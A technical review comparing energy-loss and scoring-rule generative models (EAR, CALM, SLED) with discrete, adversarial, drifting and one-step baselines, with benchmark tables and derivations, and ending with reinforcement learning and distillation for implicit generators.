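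Ge and colleagues then added generated trials to the training data of several decoders, which estimate movement or the activity of unrecorded neurons. On the maze data, the largest gain was 12.1%, for a Transformer decoder, and it fell to 8.4% after a proper hyperparameter search. AutoLFADS, an already strong decoder, improved by 0.9%. They compared these results only with training on no added data, so it is unclear whether trials from LDNS would have helped as much.

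### Discrete tokens with cross-entropy

EAR was also compared with a discrete Transformer of similar size (196 million parameters against EAR's 205 million) that predicts codebook entries with the cross-entropy loss. EAR had the better FID throughout training. But the discrete model's autoencoder reconstructs images far less faithfully than EAR's, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the loss. MAGVIT-v2, which has a better codebook, beats EAR-H with a third of the parameters. Using continuous vectors with an energy loss is therefore a good way to avoid a poor codebook, but discrete image models remain competitive.

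The discrete baseline is much stronger for text, because tokenizing text loses no information. Shao and colleagues trained CALM and ordinary Transformers on the same 230 billion tokens and compared their BrierLM scores on Wikipedia text. The table lists the models by training compute, and CALM's figures include its autoencoder.

| Model | BrierLM | Parameters | Training compute ($10^{20}$ operations) | Compute per generated token ($10^8$ operations) |
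|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-M | 5.72 | 371M | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Transformer-S | 6.05 | 281M | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| CALM-L | 6.58 | 735M | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Transformer-M | 7.07 | 465M | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| CALM-XL | 8.53 | 1.82B | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Transformer-L | 8.98 | 849M | 22.5 | 15.0 |

CALM-M comes close to the smallest Transformer's score with 44% less training compute and 34% less compute per generated token. No two models in the table have the same score or compute, so the remaining comparisons interpolate linearly between neighbouring Transformers. With CALM-L's training compute, a Transformer would have a BrierLM score of about 6.26, compared with CALM-L's 6.58. With CALM-XL's, it would score about 8.44, compared with 8.53, so the training saving nearly vanishes at the largest size. The saving in generation grows with size. A Transformer with CALM-XL's compute per generated token would score about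 7.5, a point less than CALM-XL. CALM's main advantage is therefore that it needs less compute for generation, but it needs more memory, since CALM-XL has more than twice the parameters of the Transformer that beats it.

The gain comes from predicting four tokens at once, not from the energy loss. With one token per vector, CALM-L did worse than its discrete counterpart and needed more compute. Chunks of two tokens nearly halved the compute with little loss of quality, and chunks of four put it ahead of the Transformers. Chunks of eight lowered the quality more sharply, and Shao and colleagues suspect that model capacity is the cause.

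Two features of the design make the result less certain. All models had a context of 2,048 steps, which is 8,192 tokens for CALM, so it could use four times as much preceding text. The comparison also relies entirely on BrierLM, which is a weak test of long text and doesn't measure how well CALM answers questions.

CALM-XL is about twice the size of EAR-H and nine times the size of SLED, though small for a language model. The later *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) also predicts vectors but is not a replication. Its model predicts the embedding of one token, then picks the nearest entry in the vocabulary. The training loss combines squared error with a contrastive term, which rewards predictions that are closer to the right embedding than to others. Naparstek reports that squared error alone led to averaging and collapse, as one would expect from the theory of scoring rules.

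Naparstek adapted a language model with 3 billion parameters in this way and compared it with the same model adapted by the usual cross-entropy loss. The vector version repeated itself far less than the baseline did when always choosing the most likely token. But on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, the vector version scored 0.849, while the baseline scored 0.946 with ordinary sampling and 0.953 with a simple penalty on repetition. These results aren't direct evidence about the energy loss, because the vector version's only random input during generation is its starting vectors, and it isn't trained to match a distribution.

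Speech suits continuous vectors better, because turning sound into tokens loses detail. Ma and colleagues trained SLED on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks. The model then had to read a text aloud in the voice of an unfamiliar speaker, given either the first three seconds of the original recording or another recording by the same person. A speech recogniser transcribed the generated speech. The table gives the recogniser's word error rate (lower is better) and the similarity of the voice to the original (higher is better).

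| System | Parameters | Error, 3-second start | Similarity | Error, other recording | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (discrete) | 0.4B | 3.8% | 0.508 | 5.9% | 0.580 |
| VALL-E 2 (discrete) | 0.4B | 2.32% | 0.529 | 2.44% | **0.678** |
| Llasa (discrete) | 8B | **1.49%** | **0.740** | – | – |
| MELLE (regression) | 0.2B | 1.98% | 0.539 | 2.10% | 0.664 |
| FELLE (flow matching) | 0.2B | 2.27% | 0.539 | 2.89% | 0.654 |
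| SLED (energy loss) | 0.2B | 1.99% | 0.515 | **1.97%** | 0.664 |
| Real recordings | – | 2.15% | 0.668 | 2.15% | 0.778 |

The comparison with VALL-E is the most informative, because both systems use the same audio autoencoder, Encodec. SLED does better on every measure with half the parameters. VALL-E also needs a second network of about 159 million parameters to predict the finer tokens, while SLED's generative head has about 35 million. SLED's advantage over VALL-E 2 is smaller, and its voices are slightly less similar to the originals than VALL-E 2's. Llasa scores far higher on similarity, which may only reflect its size.

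Ma and colleagues tested SLED on a version of the benchmark that leaves out some low-quality recordings, so it had 1,154 samples instead of the standard 1,234. SLED also depends heavily on guidance. In streaming mode, where speech starts before the whole text has arrived, its error rate measured with a second recogniser was 6.01% without guidance and about 2% with moderate guidance. SLED's error rate is also lower than that of real recordings, so clear speech scores well on this measure, which can't show whether the model reproduces the full variety of human voices.

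The best evidence for the loss itself is an ablation by Ma and colleagues. Without the spread term, the word error rate rose from 1.59% to 40.60%, and in most cases the model didn't produce speech at all. This makes MELLE's good results with a regression loss surprising. MELLE adds a "flux" term that rewards differences between neighbouring frames of sound. Ma and colleagues argue that neighbouring frames are nearly two samples of the same moment, so the term acts as an approximate spread term. This explanation is appealing, but they don't test it.

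### Adversarial training

Adversarial networks were the standard implicit generators for years, and Pacchiardi and colleagues compared them with networks trained using scoring rules on forecasting tasks. Their two small problems were Lorenz63 and Lorenz96, which are simplified, chaotic models of the atmosphere. A recurrent network took ten past observations as input and generated the next one. The adversarial methods were the original GAN and WGAN-GP, which uses the Wasserstein distance and adds a penalty to constrain the gradients of the second network, called the critic.

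Pacchiardi and colleagues tuned the adversarial models far more than the ones trained with scoring rules. They tried six learning rates for each scoring rule and kept the one with the best validation loss. They trained the GAN 392 times and WGAN-GP 1,568 times, with different combinations of learning rates, network sizes and training schedules. An adversarial loss doesn't indicate which run is best, so for each of these two methods they picked the most accurate run, the best calibrated run and the best compromise between the two. The table gives calibration error and the normalised error of the mean forecast, and lower is better for both.

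| Training | Lorenz63, calibration | Lorenz63, mean forecast | Lorenz96, calibration | Lorenz96, mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.038 | 0.0105 | **0.021** | 0.0166 |
| Kernel score (Gaussian) | 0.091 | **0.0083** | 0.220 | **0.0164** |
| GAN, best compromise | 0.359 | 0.0698 | 0.370 | 0.0763 |
| WGAN-GP, best compromise | 0.210 | 0.0914 | 0.165 | 0.0786 |
| WGAN-GP, best calibrated | **0.027** | 0.1243 | 0.057 | 0.1081 |

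One of the 1,568 WGAN-GP runs was better calibrated on Lorenz63 than the model trained with the energy score, but its mean forecast was about 12 times less accurate. No adversarial run did well on both calibration and accuracy. Training with the kernel score gave the most accurate mean forecasts, but on Lorenz96 its calibration was worse than that of the WGAN-GP run that best balanced the two, so using a strictly proper score didn't ensure a good result on its own. On the larger WeatherBench maps, the plain energy score did only modestly better than WGAN-GP, with a calibration error of 0.086 against 0.101.

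The baselines, the GAN and WGAN-GP, date from 2014 and 2017, and adversarial training has improved a great deal since then, at least for images. StyleGAN-XL, from 2022, has an FID of 2.30 with 166 million parameters and a single pass. EAR-B, the smallest EAR model, has an FID of 2.83 with 205 million parameters and needs 64 steps. Their recall is almost the same (0.53 and 0.54), so there is no sign here that the adversarial model covers less of the data. The remaining argument for scoring rules is that they need little tuning and that their loss can be used to identify the best run. These advantages matter most in forecasting, where a missing outcome is worse than a blurry image.

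### One-step image generators

EAR's main appeal was avoiding diffusion's many steps, but by late 2026 other methods did this more completely. Consistency models learn to jump from any point on the path between noise and data straight to the data. Mean-flow models learn the average velocity over a stretch of the path, so they can cross that stretch in one step. Drifting models don't use a path. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, where they compared models that turn noise into a whole image in a single network pass.

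| One-step model | Type | Generator parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCT-XL/2 | Consistency | 675M | 34.24 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | Mean flow | 676M | 3.43 |
| AdvFlow-XL/2 | Adversarial flow | 673M | 2.38 |
| iMeanFlow-XL/2 | Improved mean flow | 610M | 1.72 |
| Drifting, B/2 | Drifting | 133M | 1.75 |
| Drifting, L/2 | Drifting | 463M | **1.54** |

The small drifting model beats EAR-H, which has seven times the parameters and runs its Transformer twice in each of 64 steps. The larger drifting model matches MAR. On this benchmark, EAR's way of applying the energy loss is no longer competitive in speed or quality.

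Drifting is nonetheless a close relative of the kernel score. During training, each generated sample $x$ gets a displacement

$$V(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[k(x,Y)\,(Y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}[k(x,Y)]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[k(x,X')\,(X'-x)]}{\mathbb{E}[k(x,X')]},$$

where $Y$ is a real image, $X'$ is another generated one and $k$ is a kernel. The first term pulls the sample towards nearby data and the second pushes it away from nearby samples. The network then trains by least squares to output $x + V(x)$, with this target held fixed.

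The kernel score leads to nearly the same formula. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$, the gradient of $k(x,y)$ with respect to $x$ is $k(x,y)(y-x)/h^2$. Following the gradient of the expected kernel score therefore moves a sample in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,Y)\,(Y-x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,X')\,(X'-x)],$$

which is $V(x)$ without the denominators. Deng and colleagues likewise describe training with maximum mean discrepancy as related to a special case of their field.

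The denominators keep the Gaussian kernel's gradients from vanishing. If the only data point is 10 units away, dividing by the kernel's average cancels the point's tiny weight, and the pull has length 10.

They also change which divergence the training reduces. Up to a constant, $\mathbb{E}[k(x,Y)]$ is the density $q_h(x)$ of the data after blurring with Gaussian noise of size $h$. Its gradient is the numerator divided by $h^2$, so the first fraction equals $h^2\nabla\log q_h(x)$. Treating the second in the same way gives

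$$V(x) = h^2\big(\nabla\log q_h(x) - \nabla\log p_h(x)\big).$$

This is the difference between two gradients of log densities, as in score matching. *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) derives this link and shows that other kernels that depend only on distance, such as the Laplacian kernel that most drifting models use, add a residual term. In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) obtain the same field by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two blurred distributions.

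So drifting loses some of the convenience of a kernel score. If a context has only one real outcome, the kernel weight in the first fraction cancels and the pull is just $y - x$. Averaged over outcomes, this pull points to the mean of the data, as in least-squares regression. (Deng and colleagues also normalise across the batch, so in their version the weights don't cancel completely.) Drifting therefore works better with many real outcomes per context, which image classes provide. With 64 generated images per class, the FID was 20.43 with one real image per class and 8.46 with 64. The energy loss needs only one outcome per context, which suits text and weather, where a context hardly ever occurs twice.

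Drifting can also fail to correct the proportions of well-separated clusters. Suppose the data has half its probability in each of two distant clusters and the generator puts 85% of its samples in the first. Inside that cluster the ratio of the two densities is constant, so its gradient is zero and the samples don't move. Zhang and colleagues show this in a toy experiment. Under the energy loss, a sample in the middle of the first cluster is pulled towards the second in proportion to the data there (0.5) and pushed away in proportion to the generated samples there (0.15). The net pull doesn't weaken with distance.

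The largest single improvement in drifting came from computing its field from distances between features of a pretrained image network. In the setting of Deng and colleagues, this lowered the FID from 214.6, for a classical generator trained with a kernel score, to 18.61. Normalisation and guidance then reduced it to 8.46, and the remaining gains came from a better feature network and longer training. Deng and colleagues could not make drifting work on ImageNet without a feature network, even in an autoencoder's latent space. EAR doesn't need one because it generates each image in short vectors.

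This complicates the comparison of FID scores, because FID also measures distances between features of a pretrained network, and a lower FID may partly reflect that overlap. The best drifting model was trained on features that had been tuned to classify images, and in a shorter run this tuning improved FID from 4.28 to 3.36. Robot control allows a comparison without any feature network. There, a one-step drifting model did about as well as the 100-step diffusion model it replaced. It succeeded more often on some tasks (56% against 36% in the first phase of a block-pushing task) and less often on others (67% against 73% for hanging a tool from camera images).

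Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of matching feature distributions by fine-tuning the same one-step generator with the same recipe for 10 epochs. They measured the results with FDr⁶, which is based on the Fréchet distance and is better when lower. Matching means and covariances scored 13.05, transport between batches of samples 12.58, drifting with a Gaussian kernel 12.29, and their own method MGFlow, which fits mixtures of Gaussians, 11.32. These differences are small compared with the effect of the feature network. The test didn't include the energy loss, so its score under this recipe is unknown.

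Other papers extend drifting. *DriftXpress* (2026) speeds it up by approximating the kernel, and *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models* (2026) builds the field from gradients of the kernel, which lets the method handle data on a sphere and discrete sequences such as DNA.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve language models after the initial training, usually relies on the policy gradient. For a reward $R(x)$, the gradient of the expected reward is

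$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

so the model raises the log-probability of outputs with high rewards. An implicit generator has no $\log p_\theta(x)$. For images or robot actions, one can sometimes pass a gradient from the reward back through the sample itself, but only if the reward is differentiable. In CALM the decoder picks discrete tokens, which blocks that gradient. One could estimate a chunk's probability by drawing many chunks and counting matches, but the estimate is zero for most rare chunks, and its logarithm is then minus infinity.

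Shao and colleagues list reinforcement learning for CALM as an open problem. The theory of scoring rules suggests one route. Draw outputs $y$ from the current model $p_{\text{old}}$, give each a positive weight such as $w(y) = e^{R(y)/\beta}$, and train on these outputs with the energy loss multiplied by the weight. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[w(y)\,L(p,y)\big] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[L(p,y)\big], \qquad p^*(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p_{\text{old}}(y)}{Z},$$

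where $Z$ is the average weight. Since the energy loss is strictly proper, the best model is exactly $p^*$, the old distribution tilted towards high rewards. $\square$ Suppose the model gives output A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and only B earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, B's weight is 7.39 and its probability rises to 0.45 after one round and 0.86 after two.

The weight has to multiply the spread term as well as the fit term, or the optimum shifts. It also has to be positive, because a negative weight would reward the generator for moving its samples away from $y$ without limit. Policy gradients allow negative weights, so they can push probability away from bad outputs directly. For long texts the weights would vary enormously, so a few outputs would dominate each update. Experiments are needed to show how well this works on a model like CALM.

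Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Computing this divergence also requires probabilities, but the energy distance can replace it. For any prefix, two samples from each model are enough to estimate all three terms of the distance without bias.

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for each next token. When these probabilities can't be computed, the student can instead train with the energy loss on text that the teacher generates. The optimum is still the teacher's distribution, but the gradients are noisier because one sampled outcome carries far less information about a step than a list of 50,000 probabilities. The teacher can reduce the noise of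 the fit term by generating several continuations of the same prefix, which real data can't provide. CALM's encoder noise has the same effect, but the teacher's continuations also cover different possible texts.

Zhang and colleagues used a related approach, MGFlow, to train FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, to generate an image in one step instead of its usual four. MGFlow compares the features of generated images with those of reference images and needs no output probabilities. The one-step version scored higher than the four-step original on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what was requested, and on PickScore, which predicts human preferences. The model is more than twice the size of CALM-XL, but Zhang and colleagues started from a trained model and did not use an energy loss.
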